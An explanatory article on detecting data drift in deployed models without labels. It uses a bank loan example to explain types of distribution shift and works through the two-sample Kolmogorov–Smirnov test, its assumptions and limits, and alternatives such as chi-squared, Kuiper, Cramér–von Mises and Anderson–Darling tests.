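# Detecting data drift without labels: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, other two-sample tests and their limits

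## What changes when data drift, and what can be seen without labels?

Data drift is a change over time in the data that a deployed machine-learning model receives. The model learns from past examples, each of which pairs an input (a description of a case) with a label (the correct answer), and its predictions stay reliable only while new cases resemble the old ones closely enough. When prices rise, customers change their habits or a sensor ages, an unchanged model can start to make more mistakes. Engineers can detect this directly by comparing predictions with labels, but in many applications the labels arrive months late or never. They then use a statistical test to compare recent inputs with older ones, usually the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which checks whether two sets of numbers plausibly come from the same distribution.

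### A loan model and its late labels

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on personal loans. The input X is what the bank knows about an applicant on the day of application, such as income, existing debts and credit score. The label Y is 1 if the borrower defaults within twelve months and 0 otherwise, and the model estimates the probability that Y = 1. This definition of Y follows banking practice. The Basel Framework, the international rules on bank capital published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), uses a one-year probability of default for loans to companies, governments and banks, and its standardised approach treats a loan more than 90 days past due as in default.

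An application from March therefore cannot be labeled good until the following March, though it can be labeled bad sooner if the borrower defaults, for example in month five. The credit-card data in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) have the same uneven delay, with a nine-month window. A customer who defaults enters the data on the day of the default, and a customer who does not default enters exactly nine months after opening the account. Only 3,536 of the 196,587 rows, about 1.8%, are defaults, so even a long wait yields few of the cases that matter most.

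Counting every loan that has not yet defaulted as good produces some wrong labels, because some of those loans will default later. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) trained mortgage-default models this way in *Drift or Immaturity*. For the six youngest years of loans, the predicted default rates were too low, with a median error of 59–66%. They also proved that ADWIN, a common drift detector that discards older data once recent averages look different, ends up keeping only the youngest loans if it has enough of these provisional labels, even when nothing has changed except the age of the loans. The time outcomes take to appear also varies. According to *credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019*, from the US consumer-finance regulator (CFPB), about 8% of the cards that US lenders issued in 2016 had become delinquent after some four years, while cards issued in 2021 reached that share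 in just over two.

Label delays differ between fields, and so do estimates of them. Solozobov's *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives delays of 12 to 36 months for consumer credit and 30 to 180 days for fraud. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives delays of days for card fraud and years for clinical outcomes. Its card-fraud figure assumes that customers who have not complained by then have no fraud to report.

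Some labels never arrive. For example, a bank does not find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Other labels exist only if someone pays an expert to produce them. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that labels bought just to check a model are wasted when the model turns out to be fine.

### Which part of the data has moved?

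The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of applicant and outcome. It splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X)

P(X), the marginal distribution of the inputs, describes who applies. P(Y|X), the conditional distribution that the model tries to estimate, gives the chance of default for an applicant of a given description. The joint distribution P(X,Y) can be factored as P(X) · P(Y|X) or as P(X|Y) · P(Y), where P(Y) is the overall default rate and P(X|Y) describes what defaulters and repayers look like. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a review of more than 130 publications, uses "drift" to mean any change in P(X,Y) over time.

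In this invented example, income is the only input and is either low or high. In the year the bank built its model, 20% of applicants had low incomes. Of these, 10% defaulted, against 2% of the rest, so the overall default rate was 3.6%. A few years later the rate has doubled to 7.2%. Three different changes could each explain the increase.

Under *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the bank might start advertising to students, so that low-income applicants make up 65% of the total, while each kind of applicant remains as risky as before.

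Under *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, the share of borrowers who default might double while the mix of incomes stays the same among defaulters and among repayers. This assumption suits cases in which the label causes the input. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the example of pneumonia, where an epidemic changes how many people are ill but need not change how the illness looks on an X-ray. In lending, label shift is a less natural assumption because causation mostly runs the other way, from a borrower's circumstances to default. However, because defaults are rare, a bank may train its model on a sample in which half the borrowers defaulted. Label shift then holds by construction when the bank applies the model to ordinary applicants.

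Under *pure concept shift*, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. Interest rates jump, and the same mix of people defaults twice as often.

| | Low-income share of applicants | Default rate, low income | Default rate, high income | Overall default rate | Model's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original year | 20% | 10% | 2% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Covariate shift | 65% | 10% | 2% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
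| Label shift | 21.3% | 18.8% | 4.1% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Pure concept shift | 20% | 20% | 4% | 7.2% | 3.6% |

The last column assumes a model that had learned the original default rates perfectly. Its forecast is right under covariate shift and about half the true rate in the two rows below. Covariate shift can still hurt a real model, which may have learned little about students if its training data included few of them.

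Real examples are also harder to classify than invented ones. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift. But if prices rise along with wages, an income of 30,000 buys less than it did, so the risk of default at that income goes up and P(Y|X) changes as well.

A better-documented change in P(Y|X) occurred in the American mortgage market. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006, which lenders increasingly sold on to investors. The lenders came to care only about the borrower characteristics they had to report to those investors, so borrowers with the same reported characteristics became riskier. A default model estimated on the earlier period predicted too few defaults in the later one.

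Often both factors change, and sometimes a change in one causes a change in the other. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve study, examines US car loans during and after the pandemic. Relief programmes raised many people's credit scores, and the share of people with a subprime score (below 620) fell from about 23% to 18%. The delinquency rate on subprime car loans rose from 12% at the end of 2019 to 15% in late 2023. When the economists assigned every borrower their score from the end of 2019, the late-2023 subprime delinquency rate was 10.4% instead of 15.2%, while the overall rate was 3.5% either way. Much of the apparent deterioration came from people moving out of the subprime category, so a score of 600 in 2023 no longer described the same sort of borrower as in 2019.

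Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, called the terminology for drift "non-uniform and inconsistently applied", and it has not settled since. Many authors call a change in P(X) *virtual drift* and a change in P(Y|X) *real drift*. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, use these terms whether or not the other factor changes, whereas Tan and colleagues require the other factor to stay fixed and speak of mixture drift when both change. "Prior probability shift" is even more ambiguous. In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) it means a change in the class proportions alone, while Webb and colleagues list it as another name for a change in P(Y|X). The terms covariate shift, label shift and pure concept shift are safer, because each definition specifies both what changes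 and what stays fixed.

### What a statistical test can and cannot conclude

Suppose the bank compares last month's applicants with those from the year it built the model. The two groups will differ a little by chance even if nothing has changed. A hypothesis test is a way to decide whether the difference is larger than chance would readily produce. It starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that both samples come from the same distribution. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis is true.

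One way to compute a p-value, used in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022), is to pool the two samples, shuffle which case belongs to which sample, measure the difference again, and repeat this B times. The p-value is one more than the number of shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the real one, divided by B + 1. If 12 of 999 shuffles did, p = 13/1000 = 0.013. The p-value estimates how often a difference at least this large would appear if nothing had changed. People often misread it as the probability that nothing has changed, but the calculation assumes that nothing has changed, so it can't measure how likely that is.

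The bank chooses a *significance level* α in advance and raises an alarm whenever p falls below it. With α = 0.05, a test on unchanged data gives a false alarm about one time in twenty. *Power* is the probability that the test raises an alarm when a given change has occurred. It can be very low, and it grows with the size of the change and the number of cases.

In the label-shift row of the table, the only visible change is in the low-income share of applicants, which rises from 20% to 21.3%. With 1,000 applicants in each sample and α = 0.05, a standard test for a difference between two proportions has a power of roughly 11%. The bank would get no alarm in about nine months out of ten, even though its default rate had doubled. To raise the power to 80%, it would need about 14,600 applicants in each sample.

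The absence of an alarm does not show that the data are unchanged. Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a p-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it. Evidence of stability requires a different tool, such as an equivalence test, in which the user states the largest change that would not matter and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Collecting more data helps, but no sample size is large enough to detect every possible drift. Hinder and colleagues note that 100 cases may be enough for one data stream while 10,000 are too few for another, because a change can be arbitrarily small. Designers of drift detectors therefore tend to limit false alarms and accept that they will miss some changes.

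### The four stages of a drift detector

Lu and colleagues divide a drift detector into four stages, and Hinder and colleagues keep the same scheme for detectors that work without labels.

The first stage is to choose a *reference window* of cases that represent normal conditions and a *current window* of recent cases. The bank could fix the reference at the year it built the model, or let it slide along just behind the current month. A fixed reference will keep producing alarms about any lasting change, even one the bank already knows about. A sliding reference can miss a slow drift, because both windows drift together. The boundary between the windows also matters, because if each contains cases from before and after the change, their averages may look alike. Hinder and colleagues warn that in severe cases this makes the drift undetectable.

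The next step is to summarize each window. For a single number such as income, the summary can be a histogram or a cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of cases at or below each value. The KS test uses the cumulative distribution function. Images and long lists of features first need a shorter description, such as the model's output probabilities.

The third stage reduces the two summaries to one number that measures how far apart they are. For the KS test, this is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI). It multiplies the change in each histogram bin's share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results across bins.

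The last stage turns the number into a decision, using either a p-value or a fixed threshold. Lu and colleagues regard a distance without a hypothesis test as meaningless for detecting drift, since it can't distinguish a change from noise. Practitioners are often less strict, and a common rule of thumb in finance is to treat a PSI above 0.2 as drift. For the invented loans, the PSI for income is about 0.90 under covariate shift, 0.001 under label shift and exactly 0 under pure concept shift, so the rule signals drift only in the case where the model's forecasts are still right.

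If the bank had labels for both windows, it could compare any of five distributions, P(X,Y), P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X), and Polo and colleagues set up a separate null hypothesis for each. Without labels, it can observe only P(X) and the distributions of quantities calculated from X. The model's scores are calculated from X, so monitoring them instead of the applicants' incomes does not let the bank observe the other four distributions.

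Polo and colleagues also give a way to measure how much this leaves out. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a new distribution lies from an old one, which is zero when the two are identical. The divergence of the joint distribution splits in the same way as the distribution itself, with the conditional part averaged over the new inputs:

KL(X,Y) = KL(Y|X) + KL(X)

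Only the last term can be estimated from unlabelled data. Under covariate shift, that term is the whole divergence, and in the label-shift example it is about 4% of the total. Under pure concept shift it is zero. In Solozobov's experiment on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club, an artificial change confined to P(Y|X) accordingly had no effect on any of four label-free monitors.

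## How does the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test work?

For a single numeric feature, such as applicants' incomes, the KS test covers the last three stages of a drift detector, from summarizing the windows to computing a p-value. The steps involve only sorting and counting, so a reader can work a small case by hand.

### Finding the largest gap

Let n be the number of cases in the reference window and m the number in the current window. The empirical distribution function of the reference window, F(x), is the share of its values that are less than or equal to x, and G(x) is the same share for the current window. Both are step functions. F starts at 0, rises by 1/n at each reference value and ends at 1, while G rises by 1/m at each current value. The KS statistic is the largest vertical distance between them:

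D = sup over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

Here sup (supremum) means the maximum. F and G change only at observed values, so a program finds the maximum by sorting the two samples together and checking the gap between F and G at each value.

Suppose the reference window holds five incomes, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and the current window holds {3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5}, all in tens of thousands.

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
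|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(x) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The largest gap is D = 0.6, which occurs at 3, 4 and 5. At an income of 3, F is 0.6 because 60% of the reference applicants have incomes of 3 or less, and G is 0 because none of the current applicants do. SciPy's Python function *ks_2samp* returns D along with a value at which the largest gap occurs and the direction of the gap, so the bank can see where in the income range the two windows differ most.

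### Counting the orderings

Whether 0.6 is a large gap depends on how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. Sorting the ten incomes by size and labelling each one R for reference or C for current gives R R R C R C R C C C. If the null hypothesis is true, all ten incomes come from the same distribution, so the 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 possible orders of five Rs and five Cs are equally likely. The p-value is the share of these orders that give a gap of 0.6 or more.

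We can avoid listing all 252 arrangements by treating each one as a walk that goes up one step for an R and down one step for a C, as Cui, Li and Liu (2025) do in *Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary*. The walk starts and ends at 0, and D is its greatest distance from 0, divided by 5. The example's walk climbs to 3, so D = 3/5.

A trick called the reflection principle counts the walks that reach +3. Take any such walk and turn every step after its first arrival at 3 upside down. The original walk had to come back from 3 to 0, so the altered walk goes from 3 to 6. A ten-step walk that ends at 6 has eight steps up and two down, and C(10,8) = 45 walks fit that description. Each of them matches exactly one of the original walks, so 45 walks reach +3. By symmetry another 45 reach −3. No walk reaches both, because going to 3, then to −3, then back to 0 takes twelve steps. The p-value is therefore

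p = 2 · C(10,2) / C(10,5) = 90/252 ≈ 0.36

since C(10,2) and C(10,8) are the same number. A gap this large would appear in more than a third of comparisons even if nothing had changed, so these ten incomes are no evidence of drift, although every current income is 2.5 higher than its counterpart in the reference window. A gap of 0.8 has a p-value of 20/252, or 0.079. Only when every current income lies above (or below) every reference income does D reach 1, with p = 2/252 ≈ 0.008.

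With larger samples some walks do reach both sides, and the formula needs correction terms. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, give the general version for windows of equal size n, which Boris Gnedenko and Vladimir Korolyuk published in the early 1950s. With k = nD,

p = 2 · [C(2n, n+k) − C(2n, n+2k) + C(2n, n+3k) − …] / C(2n, n)

The method itself is older. Wei and Dudley trace repeated reflections back to Louis Bachelier, who applied them to random walks in 1901.

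The reference window usually holds more cases than the current one, and reflection then no longer gives a simple formula. A program can instead fill in a grid in which the point (i, j) means that the first i + j values in the sorted list include i reference values and j current ones. If |i/n − j/m| is D or more, the program writes 0 there. Otherwise it adds the numbers at (i−1, j) and (i, j−1), which gives the number of ways to reach the point with the gap always below D. The number at (n, m), divided by the total number of arrangements, is the probability of a smaller gap than the observed one, and the p-value is one minus that. Viehmann (2021), in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values*, notes that this subtraction loses accuracy when p is tiny, and avoids it by tracking the share of walks that have already reached a gap of D or more. SciPy attempts an exact calculation when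 both windows hold fewer than 10,000 cases and uses a large-sample approximation otherwise.

### Why the shape of the distribution does not matter

The count of 252 arrangements used only the order of the incomes, so it would be the same for the ages of bank accounts or the model's scores, however skewed their distributions. MIT's lecture notes *Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Tests* (2015) state the general theorem that, for given n and m, D has the same distribution under the null hypothesis whatever continuous distribution the data come from. Continuity matters because it rules out ties, so the order is always well defined. The bank can therefore apply one threshold to every continuous feature without first working out its distribution.

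For the same reason, D stays the same if the bank takes the logarithm of every income or applies any other strictly increasing function to both windows, as *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011) also points out. But the function must be the same for both windows. Some data pipelines subtract each batch's average before passing the data on. In the example, this would turn both windows into {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2}, and D would fall from 0.6 to 0.

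The test has a similar problem when it compares a sample with a theoretical curve that was fitted to that same sample. Cui and colleagues simulated 2,000 samples of 100 values from a normal distribution and tested each at α = 0.05. The usual threshold gave false alarms in 5.1% of samples when they used the true curve, but in essentially none when they fitted a normal curve to each sample, because the fitting had already removed most of the gap between the sample and the curve. When they instead set the threshold by repeating the fit on simulated samples, the rate returned to 4.4%.

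### The threshold for large windows

Andrey Kolmogorov published the one-sample case in an Italian actuarial journal in 1933. He proved that when a sample comes from a specified continuous distribution, the largest gap between the sample's step function and the true curve has a distribution that does not depend on the curve, and he found the limit of that distribution as the sample grows (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Kolmogorov test*). Nikolai Smirnov extended the result to two samples in 1939 and later published a table of the limiting distribution. Feller's *On the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Limit Theorems for Empirical Distributions* (1948) gave simpler derivations of both limits.

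When both windows come from the same continuous distribution, D shrinks towards 0 as they grow. Smirnov's theorem multiplies it by a factor that offsets the shrinking. As n and m increase, for any λ > 0,

P( √(nm/(n+m)) · D > λ ) → 2 · [exp(−2λ²) − exp(−8λ²) + exp(−18λ²) − …]

At the significance levels people use, everything after the first term is negligible. Setting 2·exp(−2λ²) equal to α gives λ = √(ln(2/α)/2), which is 1.358 for α = 0.05 and 1.628 for α = 0.01. The test therefore raises an alarm at the 5% level when

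D > 1.358 · √((n+m)/(nm))

With 1,000 applicants in each window, the critical value is 0.061. The bank gets an alarm if, at some income level, the share of applicants at or below that level differs between the windows by more than about 6.1 percentage points. Enlarging the reference window to 12,000 lowers the critical value to 0.045, but even an unlimited reference window would lower it only to 0.043, because the sample of 1,000 current applicants would still be noisy.

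The approximation is rougher for small windows. For five cases in each window, it compares with the exact count as follows.

| D | Exact p-value | Limit law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| 0.6 | 0.357 | 0.329 |
| 0.8 | 0.079 | 0.082 |
| 1.0 | 0.008 | 0.013 |

Viehmann quotes the statistician J. L. Hodges, who in 1957 compared samples of 12 cases with samples of 13 to 18 and called the approximation "highly inaccurate". It improves slowly as the samples grow. For windows of 100 and 80 cases and a gap of 0.12, Cui and colleagues calculate an exact p-value of 0.506, while the limit law gives 0.544. Wei and Dudley checked every pair of unequal sizes between 101 and 200 and found that, wherever the limit law gave a p-value of 0.05 or less, it was at least 5% higher than the exact one. Using the limit law at these sizes therefore produces slightly fewer alarms than α allows.

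An exact calculation does not always give the chosen false alarm rate α either, because D can take only certain values. With 20 cases in each window, the possible p-values jump from 0.081 to 0.0335, so a test at the 5% level gives false alarms 3.35% of the time, according to the MIT notes. Removing one case from one window gives D many more possible values and makes a rate of 5.03% possible.

### A guarantee for every sample size

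A limit law makes no promise about any particular sample size. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality does. Let F be the empirical distribution function of n independent draws, and let F* be the true cumulative distribution function. Then, for every n and every ε > 0,

P( sup over x of |F(x) − F*(x)| > ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved this in 1956 with an unspecified constant in place of the first 2. Pascal Massart showed in 1990 that 2 is enough and that no smaller constant works in general.

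For the bank, the inequality means that the step function of 1,000 incomes stays within 0.043 of the true curve at all income levels at once, with a probability of at least 95%. It holds for every distribution, including those with ties, but fails if the draws depend on each other. It only concerns how well a sample represents its own source, so it can't show whether that source is still the one the model was trained on.

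The bound for two samples replaces n by nm/(n+m) and the true curve by the second sample's step function, but the constant 2 is not always large enough. Wei and Dudley proved that for windows of equal size n, the constant 2 works only when n is at least 458. For n between 4 and 457, a constant of 2.16863 is enough. In the example with five incomes a side, this bounds the p-value by 0.358, and the exact value is 0.357. For unequal windows, they confirmed the constant 2 by computer for sizes up to 200, apart from a few cases with three or fewer observations in each window, and conjectured that it also works for larger sizes.

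DKW-type bounds are also useful when the two distributions differ, because the bank may want to know how big the difference is, which a p-value alone does not show. *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (Underwood and Paillusson, 2024) bounds the distance between the observed D and the true gap between the underlying distributions. With 1,000 cases in each window, D is within about 0.072 of the true gap at least 95% of the time. An observed D of 0.10 would be compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.17.

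### Independence, one dimension and ties

All of these results assume independent draws. If a logging fault records every applicant twice in both windows, D does not change, but the doubled sample size lowers the threshold by a factor of √2. With large windows, this raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 31%. Real data have milder versions of the same problem. One customer may apply several times in a month, and a sensor reading taken each minute mostly repeats the previous one.

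The test also only works on values that can be sorted from smallest to largest, so it handles one feature at a time. A bank that records 50 features per applicant has to run 50 tests or summarize each applicant with one number.

Ordinary business data most often break the third assumption, that values are continuous. Incomes are round numbers, credit scores are integers, and many applicants have exactly zero debt. When several cases share a value, F and G jump at the same point and some of the intermediate gaps disappear. D then tends to be smaller than the theory expects, so the standard p-value is too large. *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests* (2015) describes this effect in a radiation detector that sorts gamma-ray energies into bins. With large samples, shared values do not make false alarms more frequent, because the limit law is still an upper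 bound, as the MIT notes explain. However, the test misses more real changes.

Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev (2026), in *Efficient exact calculation of p-values*, measured the effect of repeated values in an example from reinsurance, where a contract may record all losses below one amount as a single value and all losses above another amount as a second. Half of the cases shared the lowest value and a fifth shared the highest. For one gap between the samples, the formula for continuous data gave p = 0.27, but the correct p-value was about 0.17. The error can be larger when a feature has only two possible values. If income is recorded only as low or high, 20% of applicants have low incomes and each window holds 1,000 cases, the standard threshold of 0.061 gives a false alarm in about 0.07% of comparisons instead of 5%.

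The permutation test described earlier solves the problem of ties, because the tied values stay in the data being shuffled and each reshuffled D reflects them. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) recommends it for small samples and for data that are not continuous, and *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) notes that it is exact without relying on the limit law. Dimitrova and colleagues extended the grid count to give the permutation p-value without random shuffling, and their R function KS2sample is fast enough for samples of many thousands.

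### Categories and the chi-squared test

Permutation does not help with a feature that has no natural order, such as the purpose of a loan. A program can number the purposes 1 to 4 and run the KS test on the numbers, but the result depends on the numbering. Suppose each window holds 1,000 applications:

| Purpose | Reference | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 250 | 300 |
| Home repairs | 250 | 300 |
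| Paying off other debts | 250 | 200 |
| Other | 250 | 200 |

With the categories numbered in this order, the cumulative shares differ by 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, so D = 0.10 and the standard p-value is about 0.0001. If home repairs and paying off other debts swap numbers, the differences become 0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0. D falls to 0.05, p rises to 0.16, and the test no longer signals drift, although the data are the same.

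The usual test for categories is the chi-squared test, which ignores order. It starts from the counts that the null hypothesis would lead one to expect. Cars account for 550 of the 2,000 applications, or 27.5%, so if nothing had changed each window should hold about 275 of them. The test then adds up, over every category in both windows,

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Under the null hypothesis, when counts are large, this sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. The shape of the distribution depends on the degrees of freedom, which here are the number of categories minus one. In the example, χ² is 20.2, well above the 5% critical value of 7.81 for three degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.00015. Renumbering the purposes doesn't change these results. The approximation is poor when some expected counts are very small. A common rule of thumb is to have an expected count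 of at least five in each cell, and analysts often merge rare categories to meet it.

With two categories, the chi-squared test is the same as the standard test for a difference between two proportions. With the low-income share at 20% and 1,000 applicants in each window, it raises an alarm at a difference of about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 6.1 points for the KS test at its standard threshold.

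The chi-squared test can also handle a continuous feature if the bank first sorts the values into bins, but the result then depends on the choice of bins, and the test ignores their order. A shift of applicants into the next income bin counts the same as an equal shift into the farthest one. In 1951, Massey's *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Goodness of Fit* cited indications that the KS test was better than the chi-squared test for comparing a sample with a theoretical distribution, and described it only for continuous data.

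## How large a change does the test detect?

The KS test raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold, and the threshold falls as the windows grow. The same change in applicants' incomes can therefore go undetected at a bank with a hundred applicants a month but trigger an alarm every month at a bank with a million.

### Sample size and the smallest visible shift

With n cases in each window and α = 0.05, the threshold is 1.358 · √(2/n), so a hundred times more data makes it ten times smaller. To translate it into a change in the feature, suppose that the feature follows a normal distribution and that its mean rises by δ standard deviations while its spread stays the same. The two cumulative curves are then farthest apart halfway between the old mean and the new one. There the old curve stands at Φ(δ/2) and the new one at 1 − Φ(δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard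 normal distribution. The true gap is

D = 2Φ(δ/2) − 1 ≈ 0.4δ

and the approximation is good for small shifts.

| Cases in each window | Critical D at α = 0.05 | Shift of the mean that produces this gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| 100,000 | 0.0061 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0048 |

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations gives a gap of 0.04, which equals the critical value at about 2,300 cases per window. With a million cases per window, a shift of about 0.005 standard deviations reaches the critical value. If applicants' yearly incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000, that is a rise of 100 in the average.

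A true gap equal to the critical value does not guarantee an alarm, because the observed D varies from sample to sample. D tends to exceed the true gap because it is the largest gap at any point, and noise widens the gap at some points. For the shift of 0.1 with 2,300 cases in each window, the power is roughly 80%. A t-test, which compares only the two means, would have a power of about 92%. It is the best choice if the bank knows that only the mean can move, but it has almost no power against a change in spread that leaves the mean unchanged.

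### Changes that affect only a few cases

Suppose a software fault replaces the income of 1% of applicants with a meaningless number. If F is now the true distribution of incomes and H the distribution of the meaningless numbers, the current window follows G = 0.99F + 0.01H, so

F − G = 0.01 · (F − H)

F and H both lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 0.01, whatever the new values are. A gap of 0.01 equals the critical value only when each window has about 37,000 cases. With 1,000 cases per window, the critical value is six times the largest gap the fault can cause. About ten applicants would have a recorded income of 999,999,999, and the KS test would almost never detect them.

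The bank can do better here with a much cruder check, counting the values outside the range of ordinary incomes. If there are ten such values and all are in the current window, the chance of that under the null hypothesis is about one in a thousand, because each value is equally likely to fall in either of two equal windows.

The KS test is less sensitive to changes in the tails because it uses the same threshold at every point of the distribution. Under the null hypothesis, the random gap between the two step functions is widest near the median and narrow near the ends. At the income that only 1% of applicants exceed, the gap is typically a fifth as large as at the median. A gap of 0.01 may therefore be ordinary at the median but strong evidence of a change at the top.

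### Tests that use more than the largest gap

Several older tests start from the same two step functions F and G and combine the gaps differently. Kuiper's test adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest gap in the other:

V = max(F − G) + max(G − F)

The Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared gaps at all N = n + m values in the pooled sample:

T = (nm/N²) · Σ (F − G)²

The Anderson–Darling test also adds squared gaps, but divides each one by a quantity proportional to its variance under the null hypothesis. With i standing for a value's position in the sorted pooled sample, and the sum running up to i = N − 1,

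A² = nm · Σ (F − G)² / (i(N − i))

The divisor is small at both ends of the list, so gaps in the tails get more weight.

The KS test gave p = 0.36 for the ten incomes in the worked example. The Cramér–von Mises statistic for the same data is 0.45, just short of its large-sample 5% critical value of 0.461, because it includes the long run of moderate gaps, while the KS statistic uses only the largest gap.

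Kuiper's test needs fewer cases than the KS test to detect a change in spread. If the standard deviation grows by 10% and the mean stays the same, the new distribution has more cases at both ends, so G lies above F on the left and below it on the right. Each gap is about 0.023. The KS test uses only one of them, and its threshold falls to 0.023 only at about 6,900 cases a window. Kuiper's test uses the sum, 0.046, and needs about 2,900. The KS test needs fewer cases for a shift in the mean, because all the gaps have the same sign, so Kuiper's test has no second gap to add, and its threshold is higher. To detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, Kuiper's test needs about 3,800 cases a window and the KS test about 2,300.

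The Anderson–Darling test can detect the software fault with far fewer cases than the KS test. If all the meaningless incomes are very large, the average value of the Anderson–Darling statistic passes the 5% critical value of 2.49 at between 6,000 and 7,000 cases a window. At that size, the KS threshold is still more than twice the largest gap the fault can cause.

Simulations support this arithmetic. In *A new ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic*, Dowd (2020) drew pairs of samples with 50 cases each and set every test's threshold by reshuffling, so that all had the same false-alarm rate. When only the mean differed, most of the tests were nearly as powerful as the t-test, but the KS and Kuiper tests were less powerful. When only the variance differed, Kuiper's test was among the more powerful ones. The best general-purpose test in the comparison was Dowd's own, which measures the area between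 F and G and gives more weight to the tails. Dowd's versions of Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling add absolute gaps instead of the usual squared gaps, so the results do not carry over exactly to standard software.

*Power Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data* (Rolke, 2024) makes a much larger comparison, covering 100 two-sample cases. Most were built so that the two distributions differ only in mean, variance, skewness or heaviness of tails. No test did well in every case. In most cases where the best test had a power of about 80%, some other test was below 30%. Rolke therefore looked for a small set of tests such that, in every case, at least one had 90% of the best test's power. For continuous data, the set consists of a likelihood-ratio test by Zhang, the Epps–Singleton test, the HHG test and the Anderson–Darling test, which Cramér–von Mises could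 replace. It includes neither the KS test nor Kuiper's, though the set for discrete data includes Kuiper's. A bank that runs several tests on the same feature must also correct for the higher chance of a false alarm.

The KS test is still valid. It keeps its false-alarm rate, and with enough data it detects any difference between two cumulative distributions. But a better-suited test can help as much as several times more data, and if the bank knows in advance what kind of change to look for, the KS test is seldom the one that needs the least data.

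### A small p-value is not a large change

The test's power grows with the amount of data, so a p-value depends on both how far apart the windows are and how many cases they hold. For example, the same observed gap of D = 0.02 gives a smaller p-value when the windows are larger.

| Cases in each window | D | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.037 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | about 10⁻¹⁷ |

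In each row, the share of applicants below some income has moved by two percentage points. A monitoring dashboard that ranks features by p-value would put the last row at the top and the first at the bottom. Ranking by D would give all the rows the same rank, and a confidence interval for the true gap, such as one from Underwood and Paillusson's bounds, would show that the first row's estimate is mostly noise.

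Evidently AI, a company that makes monitoring software, demonstrated the effect on real features in *Which test is the best?* (2022). Its engineers took three numeric features from public datasets, each with at least 500,000 values, and raised every value in the current sample by 0.5% of the feature's mean. They repeated each comparison a hundred times at sample sizes from 1,000 to a million. At the usual α = 0.05, the KS test flagged this shift once the samples held more than about 100,000 values. When they fixed the sample size at 100,000 and varied the shift, the p-value was already close to zero at 1%.

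Evidently AI describes the KS test as a frequent default for numeric features and recommends it for fewer than about 1,000 observations. For larger datasets it suggests testing only a sample. Sampling reduces the number of alarms about trivial changes, but the sample size then determines which changes count as important, and nobody has stated how large those changes are. A clearer solution is to keep all the data and set a threshold on the size of the change, using a measure such as the Wasserstein distance, the area between F and G. Divided by the feature's standard deviation, this distance equals δ when the whole distribution shifts by δ standard deviations, whatever the sample size. Evidently AI's engineers set its alarm level at 0.1, and it reacted to smaller changes than the stability index that banks use.

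Whether a change of a given size also lowers the model's accuracy is a separate question, which neither a p-value nor a distance answers.
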